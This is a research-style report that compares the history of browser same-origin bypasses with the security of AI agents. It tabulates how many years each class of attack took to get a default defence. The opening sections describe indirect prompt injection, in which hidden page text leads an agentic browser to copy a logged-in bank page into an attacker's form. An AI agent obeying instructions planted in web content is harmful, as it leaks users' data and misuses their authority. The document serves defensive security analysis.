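# Browser isolation failures as a basis for forecasting the security of AI agent trust boundaries

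## Web origins, AI agents and what isolating content means

A web browser runs content from many parties at once, most of which have no reason to trust one another. Since the mid-1990s, browser makers have tried to keep one website's content away from another's, mainly through the same-origin policy, which stops scripts from one website from reading or changing another's pages. Attackers have found many ways around this rule, and browser makers have closed them at very different speeds.

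AI agents now raise a similar problem. An agent is a language model that uses tools to act on a user's behalf, and many agents read strangers' pages while logged in as their user. The browser record covers about thirty years and the agent record only a few, so the browser record could help us estimate how long agents will take to become safe in this respect, if the two problems have enough in common.

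### A bank page and an untrusted page

Suppose a user has logged in to a bank in one browser tab and opened an unfamiliar page in another. Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, use these two pages to explain the policy. If a script on the unfamiliar page tries to read the account balance, the browser compares the two pages' addresses and blocks the attempt because they don't match. The unfamiliar page could also load the bank's page in an embedded frame (an "iframe"), a window within the page that shows a second document. The user would see the bank's page there, but scripts outside the frame still could not read it.

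An agentic browser has a built-in agent that can read pages and often act on them. Examples are ChatGPT Atlas, Perplexity's Comet and Chrome with Gemini. The user could ask the agent to summarise the unfamiliar page, which has the bank in a frame. If the page contains text that the agent treats as an instruction, which is called prompt injection, the agent can copy the bank's content into a form on the attacker's page, which sends it to the attacker. Roesner and Kohlbrenner demonstrated a theft of this kind on ChatGPT Atlas in early 2026.

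The same-origin policy did not block this leak because the agent, rather than a script from another website, read the bank page and typed into the form. The browser gives the agent much the same access as the user, who is allowed to do both. Roesner and Kohlbrenner conclude that the policy in such a browser is only as strong as the agent's defences against prompt injection. The same weakness could let an attacker forge the user's actions on another site, causing an unwanted transfer rather than a leaked balance.

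The theft works only if the bank allows other sites to frame it and its cookie settings are loose enough for the framed copy to appear logged in. A bank can prevent both. But the attack can also run in the other direction, from a malicious advertisement in a frame to the sensitive page around it.

### What the policy covers and what it lets through

An origin is the scheme, host and port of a web address, which together identify one party to the browser. *The Web Origin Concept* (RFC 6454; Barth, 2011) is the written standard. Two addresses share an origin only if all three parts match. The scheme separates a website's encrypted pages from its unencrypted ones. Otherwise, someone tampering with the unencrypted pages on a public network could use them to reach the encrypted pages on the same host.

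A site is a coarser unit than an origin. It consists of the scheme plus the registered domain, so mail.example.com and shop.example.com share a site but have different origins. Barth advises against isolating content by registered domain alone, partly because software has to find where registered domains begin by checking lists that are hard to keep current. Site isolation still separates content by site, giving each site's pages their own operating-system process. An origin can also be too coarse, and Barth calls its granularity "a historical artifact". If a university puts every student's home page on one host, all the pages share an origin and have no protection from one another.

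Browsers adopted the same-origin policy unevenly. Netscape announced JavaScript, the language of web scripts, at the end of 1995 with a test version of its Navigator 2.0 browser. MacManus's *1996* dates the final version to March 1996. Netscape's own documentation, *JavaScript Security in Communicator 4.x*, says the same-origin policy began with Navigator 2.0 and mentions "necessary coverage fixes" in the next two small updates. Navigator 3.0 still had a gap. It checked origins when a script went through the list of forms on a page, but not when the script called a form by its name. Netscape fixed this only in Communicator 4.0. Navigator 3.0 also offered "data tainting" as another way to control access to parts of a page, but Netscape disabled it in the next version. Microsoft's Internet Explorer 3.0 had no same-origin policy, and a programmers' handbook of the period, *JavaScript*, warned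 that malicious scripts might steal its users' information. The policy became a written standard in December 2011, more than fifteen years after Navigator 2.0.

The standard generally forbids a page from reading another origin's content, but it allows the page to send requests to other origins, display their images, frame their pages and run their scripts. An included script gets the full authority of the page that includes it, as if the page's owner had written it. *Web-platform security guide* (De Ryck, Desmet and colleagues, 2013) describes a survey of 10,000 leading websites in which 88.45% included at least one script library from elsewhere. Barth acknowledges that a browser would be safer if it blocked all requests to other origins, but its users could not then follow a link to another origin.

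These permissions would be fairly harmless if requests were anonymous, but requests often carry cookies that identify the user. A cookie is a small piece of data that a server stores in the browser and the browser sends back with later requests. Websites use cookies to keep users logged in because the underlying protocol retains almost nothing between requests. Cookies are older than the modern idea of an origin and follow looser boundaries. *HTTP State Management Mechanism* (Barth, 2011) describes how a server on one subdomain can set a cookie that the browser will then send to a sibling subdomain, whose server may be unable to distinguish it from a cookie it set itself. The internet's standards body, the IETF, approved a revised cookie standard in December 2025, and its announcement, *Protocol Action* (2025), still refers to "many historical infelicities" that degrade security and privacy.

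A login cookie is the standard example of ambient authority, meaning permission that attaches automatically to every request. Google's *Browser Security Handbook, part 2* notes that when a script sends a request through the browser's main interface for scripted requests, the browser adds its cookies for the target site. If that site is a bank, its server receives a request with a valid login but no indication of who wanted it made. Browser vendors have since narrowed the cases in which browsers send cookies this way, but an agent working inside the user's logged-in session gets the same automatic permission with every click.

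### The confused deputy

This kind of failure is older than the web. *The Confused Deputy*, a short 1988 article by Hardy, tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that rented out time on shared computers. Tymshare wanted statistics on how customers used its compiler, the program that turned their source code into runnable code, so administrators gave the compiler permission to write files in its own directory. That directory also held the billing file. The compiler let each user name a file to receive debugging output, and one user gave the name of the billing file. The operating system found that the compiler had permission to write there, so the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

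The compiler is the confused deputy, a program tricked into using its own authority for someone else. It had authority from both the user who ran it and the company that installed it, and it could not specify whose authority it was using for a given write. Hardy points out that the code was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong later, when somebody gave the program an extra permission. His remedy is the capability, a token that both names a file and grants access to it. A user who holds no token for the billing file cannot pass one to the compiler.

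Something very similar happens to the bank when a customer installs an agentic browser. The bank's code does not change, but a new program now holds the customer's authority and can be influenced by other people's pages. Iqbal (2026), in *What It Is, Not What It Says*, applies Hardy's term to this situation, writing that a persuaded agent ends up "exercising the user's authority for content that has none". The agent is, if anything, more exposed than the compiler, because the Tymshare user could influence the compiler only through a slot meant for a file name, whereas an attacker can influence an agent through any text it reads.

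### Prompt injection and the missing origin

On 11 September 2022, Riley Goodside posted examples in which GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, was supposed to translate a passage but instead followed an instruction inside it. The next day, Willison (2022) proposed the term "prompt injection" for this problem in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. He explained that it occurred because developers combined their own instructions and someone else's text in a single string, which they sent to the model.

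Willison compared prompt injection to SQL injection, an old attack on databases. A program builds a database command by pasting in whatever a user typed, and a malicious user types something that the database runs as part of the command. Programmers prevent this by sending the command and the user's text separately, so the database never interprets the text as a command. Willison hoped for the same separation in language models, but by April 2023 he had added a note that it looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the current architecture. A few days after his first post, he had written in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* (Willison, 2022) that he knew how to beat cross-site scripting and SQL injection but had "no idea how to reliably beat" prompt injection.

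In those first examples, the hostile text arrived through the input box. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) published the first systematic study of the version that matters for browsing, which they called indirect prompt injection. An attacker without direct access to the system leaves text where a model will later retrieve it. They demonstrated the attack against Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion tools and their own test applications, and described possible harms ranging from data theft to messages that spread themselves between mailboxes. One case involved an early forerunner of the agentic browser, a chat sidebar in Microsoft's Edge that could read the open page. Instructions on the page influenced the model even when a human reader could not see them.

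The reason is that a language model reads the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and the web page as one sequence of tokens, which are short pieces of text in numerical form. It computes its output from the whole sequence. A browser, by contrast, derives a document's origin from its address and then compares origins, which either match or do not. An attacker cannot change a page's origin to the bank's by changing the page's text.

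A language model has no built-in counterpart to that comparison. A developer can label the page's text as untrusted, and vendors train models to give such text less weight. This helps, but the label is also input, and the lower weight is a learned tendency that the right text may overcome. There was some early evidence for this. Willison reports that one GPT-3 model accepted instructions and input as separate fields, and attacks through the input field still worked.

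Much of the information about who wrote what is lost before a page reaches the model. As Iqbal describes, agents usually receive a page either as a screenshot or as text extracted from its markup, and in the text version a third party's advertisement and the shop's own checkout button look alike. Third parties appear on 92% of web pages, and the median website among the top thousand includes 66 of them.

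Passing the browser's origin labels to the model would only partly fix this. When a third-party script adds something to a page, the browser treats the result as the page's own. Iqbal traced authorship on 1,270 real pages and found that the browser's standard attribution mislabelled 58.7% of third-party elements as the page's own. An origin identifies where a document came from, not who wrote each part of it. This was tolerable in browsers because text on a page, unlike a script, could do nothing by itself, but it can affect what an agent does when the agent reads it.

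For both browsers and agents, isolating content means keeping one party's content from steering actions on another party or reading that party's data. This requires a trust boundary, a line that data or commands should cross only after a check. Browsers have one at the origin. For agents, Iqbal, Roesner and Kohlbrenner all argue that software outside the model has to do a good part of the checking.

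### Three marks of maturity

People mean different things when they say a vendor has "fixed" a security problem, so it helps to date three stages separately for each bypass class, which is a family of failures that cross the same boundary in the same way. The first defence is the first protection against the class that a major vendor offers, even if it is optional. The default defence arrives when a protection is on for all users of the leading products without their having to choose it. Measured decline is a sustained fall in failures of that class, shown by repeated field measurements.

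Many years can pass between the first defence against a class of attack and a default defence, as happened with cross-site scripting. In this attack, an attacker gets a script into an honest website's page, where it runs with that website's authority. One defence is Content Security Policy, which lets a website tell the browser which scripts to accept. De Ryck and colleagues described it in 2013 as a promising extra layer, so the first defence dates from then at the latest. They also found that websites were generally slow to adopt good practice. Thirteen years later, Iqbal still cites Content Security Policy as a mechanism that websites adopt slowly and incompletely. It protects users only on websites that have written a policy, so it is far from a default defence.

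Evidence of decline is harder to find. Cross-site scripting has ranked first or second every year since 2020 in the list of most dangerous software weaknesses from MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation. The list gives rankings rather than rates, so cross-site scripting could have become rarer and kept its place if other weaknesses became rarer too, but the list doesn't show such a decline.

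The hardening lag is the number of years from the first public description of a bypass class until systems defend against it by default. For injection through retrieved content, the lag starts no later than February 2023, when Greshake and colleagues published a description of the attack.

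## How long each class of browser bypass took to fix

Hardening lag is the time from the first public description of a bypass class, even if the class had no name yet, to the date the browser turned on a defence against it by default. A default defence doesn't count if attackers later got around it or the vendor withdrew it. Browser makers rarely turn on the same protection in the same year, so the end date is Chrome's, because Chrome has the most users, and Firefox's date serves as a check.

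The same four causes recur: software treats data as code, browsers attach authority to requests automatically, a name refers to one thing when the browser checks it and another when the browser uses it, and a page can use timing or appearance to infer information it isn't allowed to read directly.

### Data read as code

Cross-site scripting is possible when a website puts unchecked text into its pages. An attacker might post a forum message containing a script, which then runs in the browser of everyone who reads the message. Or the attacker might hide the script in a link, and when a user follows it, the website copies the script from the address into the page it returns. Either way, the script runs with the website's authority, so it can read the page, including whatever the user types into a form, and send it to the attacker. Encrypting the connection doesn't help, because the user is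 connected to the real website.

Microsoft engineers began researching the problem in mid-December 1999. They considered several names on 16 January 2000, including "Unauthorized Site Scripting", and agreed on "Cross Site Scripting" the next day, according to Microsoft's *Happy 10th birthday Cross-Site Scripting!* (2009). CERT, an American centre that coordinates responses to security problems, described the problem publicly in an advisory on 2 February 2000. The next day, Shockro (2000), in *Fwd*, forwarded the advisory to the security mailing list Bugtraq and suggested that there was "nothing seriously harmful about this". CERT had not yet received any reports of real attacks.

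CERT told users that they could turn off scripts, which would break many websites, or be more selective about the links they followed. It left the repair to website developers, who had to find and change every page that repeated unchecked text. This is probably the main reason the class has lasted so long. A browser can't easily distinguish a script that the website's owner wanted from one that an attacker inserted, so the defence depended on a very large number of developers making no mistakes.

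The Samy worm of October 2005 spread by exploiting one such mistake. Samy Kamkar put a script in his profile on MySpace, then a leading social network. Anyone who opened the profile while logged in ran the script and added Kamkar as a friend without knowing it. Kamkar then realized that the script could also copy itself into each visitor's profile and reach that person's visitors. *Cross Site Scripting (XSS)*, a set of Stanford University lecture slides by Aboukhadijeh, reproduces Kamkar's log. At 12:34 pm on 4 October, Kamkar had 73 friends and decided to release the program. Within about twenty hours, more than a million users had run it.

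The worm's script sat in MySpace's own pages, so the same-origin policy allowed it to do anything there that the logged-in visitor could do. The worm used each victim's authority to spread to the next victim. The self-spreading messages that Greshake and colleagues described would work the same way.

Microsoft's *IE8 Security Part VII* shows that Internet Explorer 8 had a filter against cross-site scripting by January 2009. This first defence came at least four years before De Ryck and colleagues described Content Security Policy. The filter was on by default, but it looked only for scripts that arrived with the user's request and missed those already stored on a website. Because of this gap, and because Microsoft later dropped the filter from Edge, Internet Explorer's successor, it doesn't count here as the fix for cross-site scripting.

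Cross-site scripting still has no default defence after almost 27 years. At the end of 2009, Microsoft hoped to celebrate "the death, not the birth" of cross-site scripting ten years later. In September 2025, Microsoft's *Why XSS still matters* (2025) acknowledged that the company was still receiving a steady stream of reports, some about newly built services. The most ambitious browser defence, a built-in policy that would clean untrusted markup automatically, is still at an early stage. In July 2026, Mozilla's *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q2* (2026) said that Mozilla was still "exploring" the policy, which it wants to prevent "an entire class" of these attacks without any change to a website's code.

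### Authority attached to every request

In cross-site request forgery, an attacker's page makes the user's browser send a request to another website where the user is logged in. The browser attaches the login cookie, and the website acts on the request as if the user had made it. The attacker doesn't have to run a script or read the reply. An image can be enough, because the browser automatically requests whatever address the page gives for it.

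Sitaker (2000), in *"ClientSideTrojan" bug*, described this on Bugtraq on 9 May 2000, three months after CERT's advisory, and credited a page on the website of Zope, a web application toolkit. Sitaker called it a "confused-deputy problem", using Hardy's term from 1988, and thought the ultimate solution was probably Hardy's too, which was to make knowing an address all the permission anyone needs. An attacker who knew the address would then gain nothing by tricking someone else into using it. But this wouldn't work on the web as it was, because web addresses leak. Proxies and server logs store them, and browsers send them to the next website in the Referer header.

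The name "cross-site request forgery" came thirteen months later. John Percival, a forum software developer, had warned Bugtraq that people could misuse the images they posted in forums. Four years before the Samy worm, he also worried about a "worm" that would fill a forum with junk. On 15 June, Peter W (2001) replied in *Cross-Site Request Forgeries* that Percival had found only a small part of the problem. Many web applications were good at identifying users but "terrible at verifying origins and intent". They checked that a request had a valid login and all the necessary fields, but not that the user had really filled in the website's own form.

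Peter W argued that filtering images would achieve little, since the forged request could also come from another website or an email. The website under attack therefore needed its own defense. Each genuine form could include a one-time code that an attacker on another website could not guess. This worked well unless the website also had a cross-site scripting hole, which would let an attacker's script read the code. A simpler option was to check the Referer header, which Peter W called the "90% solution". The later paper *Cross-Site Request Forgery* reports that, in a sample of 283,945 advertisement impressions, networks widely blocked the header for privacy reasons, so a strict check would lock out honest users.

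Browser makers eventually took on part of the job. By 2016, Chrome let websites give their cookies a SameSite label, which tells the browser to withhold them from requests that come from other sites. Chromium Blog's *SameSite Cookie Changes in February 2020* (2020) announced that Chrome would begin to treat unlabelled cookies in much the same way, but February is too early a stop date because the rollout took months. According to Chromium's *Launch Timeline*, Google started with a small share of users, withdrew the change on 3 April because of the pandemic, resumed on 14 July and extended the target to all users of recent versions only on 11 August 2020. Chrome on iPhones was still not included.

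Chrome's default also has a gap. To avoid breaking websites, Google made an exception for some form submissions in the first two minutes after a website sets a cookie. Willison (2024) quotes a Mozilla engineer who says that the exception leaves many of the attacks possible, but that the change would risk breaking a lot of websites without it. Mozilla tried the same default in Firefox and reverted it. Mozilla developer baku's request for the default, *Enable sameSite=lax by default*, ended with the status "WONTFIX". Mozilla instead gave each site a separate set of cookies inside every other site that embeds it. This only partly prevents request forgery in Firefox, because it blocks forged requests from embedded images but not a form that takes the whole tab to the target website.

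Clickjacking gets around the best website defences against request forgery by making the user send a genuine request. The attacker's page loads a real shop in a frame and covers most of it with other text and pictures, leaving only the order button clickable. In Microsoft's example, the user thinks they are clicking on a cat picture but buys a laptop. The request carries the shop's correct one-time code because the form came from the shop.

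Robert Hansen and Jeremiah Grossman prepared a talk on the attack in September 2008 and named it clickjacking. Price's *Birth of a Security Feature* describes how Microsoft's Internet Explorer team chose its response. Websites already used scripts that refused to run inside a frame, but attackers had ways to disable them. One engineer built a prototype that froze the mouse for five seconds over framed content and showed the user which website they were about to click on. The team rejected it because it would have burdened everybody's browsing to stop a fairly narrow attack. Protections that were on unless a website opted out caused too many compatibility problems. So the team added support in Internet Explorer 8 for a header, X-Frame-Options, that lets a website forbid other websites to frame it.

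The X-Frame-Options header appeared in January 2009, four months after the talk, but it protected only websites that sent it. Hansen told reporters that it would do little good, according to Computerworld's *Researcher*. A year later, Microsoft's *Combating ClickJacking With X-Frame-Options* reported that other browsers and a number of websites had adopted it. No leading browser has banned framing by default, because too many legitimate websites depend on frames.

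Browsers eventually gained a default defence against clickjacking as a side effect of changes to how they handle cookies. Since August 2020, Chrome has withheld cookies without a SameSite label from framed pages of other sites. A shop framed by an attacker's page therefore usually appears logged out, and a hijacked click there can do little. Firefox has a similar effect because it keeps separate cookies for a site when it is framed by another. Websites can still opt out of Chrome's rule, as the bank does in Roesner and Kohlbrenner's example.

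### Names that change meaning

The same-origin policy compares host names, but computers connect to numerical addresses. The domain name system (DNS) translates names into addresses, and a domain's owner controls the translation. In DNS rebinding, the attacker's domain first points to the attacker's own server, which delivers a script. The attacker then points the domain to a machine inside the user's home or office network. When the script contacts that machine under the same domain name, the host names still match, so the browser lets the script read the reply. A firewall doesn't stop this because the request comes from a computer already inside the network.

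On 27 January 1996, Stephen Gibbons suggested that Java applets, small programs that ran inside web pages, might be able to connect to arbitrary hosts, but he had no machine to test this on. Graves (1996) quoted his message in a reply on a public mailing list. Three weeks later, Drew Dean of Princeton University announced that Netscape Navigator 2.0 had the flaw, and Robichaux (1996), in *Big Java security hole*, forwarded Dean's notice to other lists. CERT's warning, *Java Implementations Can Allow Connections to an Arbitrary Host* (1996), is dated 5 March, and CERT soon reported that Netscape had addressed the problem in version 2.01.

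The first defence arrived within a few months, and Netscape gave it to everyone who updated, but it didn't last. The classic browser defence became "DNS pinning", in which the browser keeps using the first address it received for a name. In 2007, Jackson, Barth and colleagues showed in *Protecting Browsers from DNS Rebinding Attacks* that pinning no longer worked, because attackers could exploit the interaction between browsers and plug-ins such as Flash and Java. With less than $100, an attacker could temporarily take over 100,000 internet addresses, enough to send spam or defraud advertisers at scale. Jackson and colleagues also designed stronger defences, which plug-in makers adopted.

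Default protection in the browser took another eighteen years. Google began optional tests of a local network permission in Chrome 138 and turned it on for users in Chrome 142 on 28 October 2025 (Google, *Chrome 142*, 2025). A public website must now ask the user before it can contact a device on the local network or a program on the user's own machine. Google said it wanted to protect routers from forged requests and make it harder to identify users by the devices around them. The permission also catches rebinding, in which an attacker changes the address a name points to. It does so because it applies to any destination that resolves to a local address, as Google (2025) explained when the tests began.

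Mozilla's *Firefox Release Notes* (2026) list the same restriction as a default for all users from 21 July 2026. Google's first version left out WebSockets, which keep a connection open, and Mozilla added them only in the test version of Firefox 154. The permission stops this class of bypass from reaching private networks, which is the larger danger to most users. It does not protect servers on the public internet, which were the targets in the spam and advertising fraud that Jackson and colleagues described.

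### Leaks through appearance and timing

Browsers have long used a different colour for links that the user has already followed. In about 2000, web developers realised that a page could exploit this by including links to many websites and checking the links' colours to learn which sites the user had visited. Those websites can't prevent this, because the attack uses nothing on them.

Around 2010, browser makers began reporting false link colours to scripts and restricted how pages could style visited links. Researchers then found indirect ways to detect visited links, such as measuring how long the browser took to redraw a link. In 2025, Chrome divided its record of visited links by site, so a link now generally appears as visited only if the user has followed it from the same site before. The site can therefore learn little from the link's colour that it couldn't already know. Counting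 from a start date of about 2000, the fix took about 25 years.

Spectre is a similar leak at the processor level. To save time, modern processors predict which instructions will come next and run them early. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, but the data it touched stays in a fast memory called the cache. A script that can measure very short times can detect what is in the cache and use that to work out data it has no permission to read. If a browser keeps pages from several sites in one process, any of them could in principle read the others' data this way. The same-origin policy can't prevent this because the script never requests anything forbidden from the browser.

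Researchers disclosed Spectre on 3 January 2018. Browser makers responded almost at once by removing the precise timing the attack relied on. Shared memory and precise timers were "effectively disabled at the start of 2018", according to Mozilla's *Security Articles*. This made the attack harder but left other sites' data within reach, and web developers wanted the features back. The lasting defence was site isolation, which puts pages from different sites in separate processes. Chrome turned it on for nearly all desktop users by July 2018, within half a year, because its engineers had started building it long before Spectre was known outside a few research teams.

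Other browsers did not have this head start. Firefox finished rolling out site isolation on desktop in late 2021. Developers were still fixing basic display problems in WebKit, Safari's engine, in September 2024, when *Cross origin iframes should not (usually) draw a background color* (Woodrow, 2024) reported that frames from other origins got an unwanted white background.

Ordinary programming errors can also expose another site's data. On 21 July 2026, Mozilla (2026) announced a fix for a high-impact bypass of the same-origin policy in Firefox's page-navigation code. Netscape was fixing similar bugs in 1996. Each bug usually takes weeks or months to fix, but there is no date by which browsers will be free of them. Site isolation limits what an attacker can reach through some of these bugs, but a single time-to-fix for the whole group would be misleading.

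### The lags side by side

The table gives each lag in years, up to Chrome's default. For cross-site scripting it gives the time that had passed by December 2026.

| Bypass class | First public description | First defence | Default defence in Chrome | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-site scripting | February 2000 | By January 2009 | None yet | More than 26.8 |
| Cross-site request forgery | May 2000 | By 2016 | August 2020 | 20.3 |
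| Clickjacking | September 2008 | January 2009 | August 2020, through cookies | 11.9 |
| DNS rebinding | January 1996 | 1996 | October 2025, for local networks | 29.8 |
| Visited-link leaks | About 2000 | About 2010 | 2025 | About 25 |
| Spectre | January 2018 | January 2018 | July 2018, on desktops | 0.5 |
| **Median** | | | | **About 22.5** |
| **Range** | | | | **0.5 to at least 29.8** |

Most of the delay came after a defence already existed. Clickjacking had one within four months and DNS rebinding within a few months more, but users then waited more than eleven and more than twenty-nine years, respectively, for effective protection by default. Request forgery was the exception, because the first browser defence took about sixteen years to appear and default protection followed only four years later. The usual obstacle was that a protection strong enough to stop the attack would also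 have broken legitimate websites.

Leaving out cross-site scripting because it is still unfixed would bias the sample towards short lags, since the classes that take longest to fix are also the most likely to be unfixed on any given day. It would also lower the median from about 22.5 years to 20.3. The average lag of the five fixed classes is 17.5 years. With cross-site scripting, the average is at least 19 years and rises for as long as that class stays open. The median won't change however long cross-site scripting takes to fix, because its lag is already longer than the two in the middle of the list.

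### What other dates would give

Some of the start dates are debatable. Counting request forgery from June 2001, when Peter W named it, instead of from Sitaker's message would shorten its lag from 20.3 years to 19.2. The choice of start date matters more for clickjacking. In June 2002, jruderman complained to Mozilla in *iframe content background defaults to transparent* that anyone could show a page like Yahoo in a frame and add items to it. Mozilla decided not to change this. The complaint was about faking a page's content and didn't mention stealing clicks, so September 2008 seems the better start date. Counting from the 2002 complaint would make the lag about 18 years, which is about 50% longer.

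Neither change affects the median much. The later date for request forgery lowers it to about 22 years, and the earlier date for clickjacking leaves it unchanged because that lag is still below the median. Cross-site scripting may also have started earlier. CERT noted in 2000 that forum hosts had "long guarded" against the stored form, and *The origins of Cross-Site Scripting (XSS)* (Grossman, 2006) traced the problem to the mid-1990s, when JavaScript arrived on pages made of frames. That earlier start would lengthen the unfinished lag from almost 27 years to about 30 without changing the median.

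The stop rule affects the result far more. If the clock stopped at the first protection that any leading browser turned on by default, even one that later failed, DNS rebinding would end in 1996, Spectre in January 2018, cross-site scripting with Internet Explorer 8 in 2009 and visited-link leaks in about 2010. The median would drop to between nine and ten years. That median measures how soon vendors ship any protection, even an inadequate one, and users who relied on DNS pinning in 2007 were not safe. The figure of "about two decades" therefore depends on requiring a defence that holds. If the rule also required Firefox to have the defence on by default, Spectre's lag would grow to almost four years and DNS rebinding's to 30.5, and request forgery would arguably still be open.

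The defaults of 2025 and 2026 have also not been tested for long. Pinning looked adequate for years before Jackson and colleagues showed how to bypass it, and the local network permission depends on users answering a prompt sensibly. If attackers find a general way around that permission, DNS rebinding will count as unfixed again.

The choice of classes also affects the median. These six are in the table because people in web security know them, and a class becomes well known partly by staying unsolved. Nobody named the gap in Navigator 3.0's checks on forms, which Netscape soon closed. A sample that included every small, quickly repaired gap would have a much shorter median. Excluding such gaps may be reasonable, since a gap that one vendor can close in one place is hardly a class, but it means the table covers only problems that grew large enough to be famous.

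Including recent classes also makes the median lag look shorter. A class first described in 2018 can't have a finished lag of more than nine years by the end of 2026, however hard it is to fix. Spectre is the only recent case in the table, and without it the median rises to about 25 years. The six lags aren't fully independent either. Those for request forgery and clickjacking ended on the same day because of the same change to cookies, so the table records at most four separate times that Chrome closed a class by default.

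## What long-run measurements of the web show

The date when browser makers turned on a defence by default doesn't show whether users were safer afterwards. Measuring a decline requires counting the same kind of failure in the same way for many years. For cross-site scripting, the longest such series was reconstructed from old copies of web pages.

The reconstruction was possible because some flaws are entirely in the code that a website sends to the browser. The server programs of the 1990s and 2000s are mostly gone, but since 1996 the Internet Archive, a non-profit library, has saved the pages and scripts they sent. A researcher can load a page from 2003 and test it almost as if it were still online. Stock, Johns and colleagues did this in *How the Web Tangled Itself* (2017) for every year from 1997 to 2016.

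### Script injection on leading sites

Stock and colleagues started with the 500 most important sites of each year, opened the first working copy of each front page and followed its links one level down. Some sites had no usable copies, which left an average of 422 sites a year and 659,710 different pages in total.

The measurements covered cross-site scripting caused by a mistake in the page's own script, not on the server. The script takes text that an attacker can influence, such as part of the page's address, and passes it to a function that may run it as code. A modified version of Chromium, the open-source browser behind Chrome, recorded where such text went. Another program then built an address containing test code meant to exploit the flaw, and a crawler visited it. If the test code ran, the site was vulnerable.

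This method produces few false alarms, but it failed on some archived pages because the test changed the address so much that the archive had no copy under the new one. So for each site without an automatic confirmation, the researchers picked one suspicious flow and read the code themselves. They confirmed a flaw in 142 of 427 cases.

A few sites were already vulnerable in 1997, before this class of vulnerability had a name. The share of vulnerable sites rose noticeably from 2003, as websites moved more of their logic into the browser, and stayed at about 12 to 14% from 2007 to 2012. It then fell to about 8% in 2016. The same group's 2013 test of live websites found about 10% of the top 10,000 vulnerable, which fits the archived series well.

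All these figures are minimums. The archive's crawler can't log in, so it never saved the account pages where an injected script could do the most damage. The tests also didn't cover flaws in server code, which were the subject of CERT's original advisory.

Stock and colleagues concluded that this form of cross-site scripting "stagnates at a high level". That seems too pessimistic, since the share of affected sites fell from 13% to 8%, a reduction of more than a third. It fell even as scripts grew longer and the average site came to load code from almost twelve other origins, nearly twice as many as in 2011. But the study covered only 422 sites a year, so the fall amounts to about twenty sites, and the series ends after only a few years of lower values. This is probably the beginning of a decline in one form of cross-site scripting on very popular sites, but it isn't enough evidence of a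 decline in cross-site scripting as a whole.

### Why one header spread faster than another

The archive also saved the headers that websites sent with their pages, so Stock and colleagues could see how quickly sites adopted each optional defence. X-Frame-Options, the header against clickjacking, reached 20% of the leading sites within two years of support in all three major browsers and more than 40% within four. Content Security Policy, which limits the scripts a page may run, had reached only about 10% after four years.

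The amount of work each defence requires explains this difference. The security benefit doesn't, because cross-site scripting is a more serious problem than clickjacking, and Content Security Policy was the main browser defence against it. An owner who is worried about clickjacking can add the framing header to the pages at risk without changing the pages themselves. Content Security Policy, by default, blocks every script written directly into a page, as well as functions that turn text into code. Older websites are full of both, so their developers have to find and rewrite this code before they switch on a useful policy, or the site will stop working. They also have to do this for the whole site, because under the same-origin policy a script injected into one unprotected page can reach the others. Scripts from advertisers and other outside companies make the work harder, since the site's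 owner doesn't control what they load.

Roth, Barron and colleagues, in *Complex Security Policy?*, tracked the use of Content Security Policy on 10,000 popular sites from 2012 to 2018. Browsers offer a trial mode that only reports what a policy would have blocked. Of the 449 sites that tried out a policy to restrict content in this mode, 251 never enforced any policy. Some owners kept correcting their lists of permitted sources for months before they gave up. These owners evidently knew about the defence and wanted it, so lack of awareness can't fully explain why sites go without it.

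Of the 1,233 sites that enforced a Content Security Policy (CSP) for at least a day, 720 used it for something easier than restricting content, such as forcing encrypted connections or controlling who could frame the page. Roth and colleagues also contacted sites that still relied on the older framing header and received more than 100 replies. Many operators had found CSP too complicated and did not know that it included a simple framing control.

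Adoption was much lower outside the group of leading sites. For *Longitudinal Study of the Use of Client-side Security Mechanisms* (2016), Chen, Desmet and colleagues examined about 18,000 European websites in September 2015. They found the framing header on 14.93% of them, about a third of the rate on the leading sites at that time, and a Content Security Policy on only 0.43%. The header was therefore about 35 times as common as the policy on these sites, but only about five times as common on the leading sites in 2016. The policy is harder to deploy, and smaller organisations have fewer developers to spare for old code, which may explain why its adoption fell further.

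Having a header is also a poor indicator of the rest of a site's security. In the first two years for which Stock and colleagues made the comparison, they found no script injection flaws on sites with the framing header. As more sites adopted it, the rate of flaws among them rose almost to the rate among sites with no such protection. Probably the early adopters were careful in general and the later ones just added a popular header. Sites that hid their cookies from scripts, a measure meant to limit the damage of cross-site scripting, were more likely to be vulnerable to it than sites with no security measures. The numbers are too small for statistical significance, but they are a reason not to assume that sites become less vulnerable as more of them adopt a protection.

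### Policies that let injected scripts run

A website can send a Content Security Policy that gives it no protection. *CSP Is Dead, Long Live CSP!* (Weichselbaum, Spagnuolo et al., 2016) measured how common this was using Google's search index, which covered about 106 billion pages. It found policies on roughly 1.7 million hosts, and 26,011 distinct policies after duplicates were removed. An attacker who had found a place to inject a script could bypass 94.72% of the distinct policies.

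Most of these policies failed because they allowed scripts written directly into the page. Of the policies meant to restrict scripts, 87.63% contained this exception. Injected scripts are usually written into the page too, so the browser would run them. Site owners probably added the exception to keep their sites working without rewriting old code, but it removed most of the policy's benefit.

Weichselbaum and colleagues then looked only at the 2,437 policies without such obvious holes and could still bypass 51.05% of them. The usual cause was the list of domains from which a page could load scripts. Listing a domain means trusting everything on it, and large domains often host something an attacker can reuse. Of the 15 domains that policies most often trusted for scripts, 14 hosted something of this kind. The median policy listed twelve domains, and 94.8% of policies of that length could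 be bypassed. The owner of a listed domain might not know about the policy and had no reason to remove the reusable part, which was harmless on its own.

They also calculated that 99.34% of hosts with a policy got no protection from it against cross-site scripting. A handful of poor templates could account for most of that figure, because about a million of the hosts ran on one of five e-commerce systems. The figure for distinct policies is therefore a better guide to how well people wrote their policies. It is also a minimum, because the researchers searched automatically and only for certain weaknesses.

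The researchers, who worked at Google, recommended replacing lists of domains with a nonce, a fresh random value that the server puts into the policy and into each of its own scripts. The browser runs only scripts that carry the nonce, so it blocks a script injected by an attacker, who can't guess the value. Peter W proposed a similar one-time code for forms in 2001.

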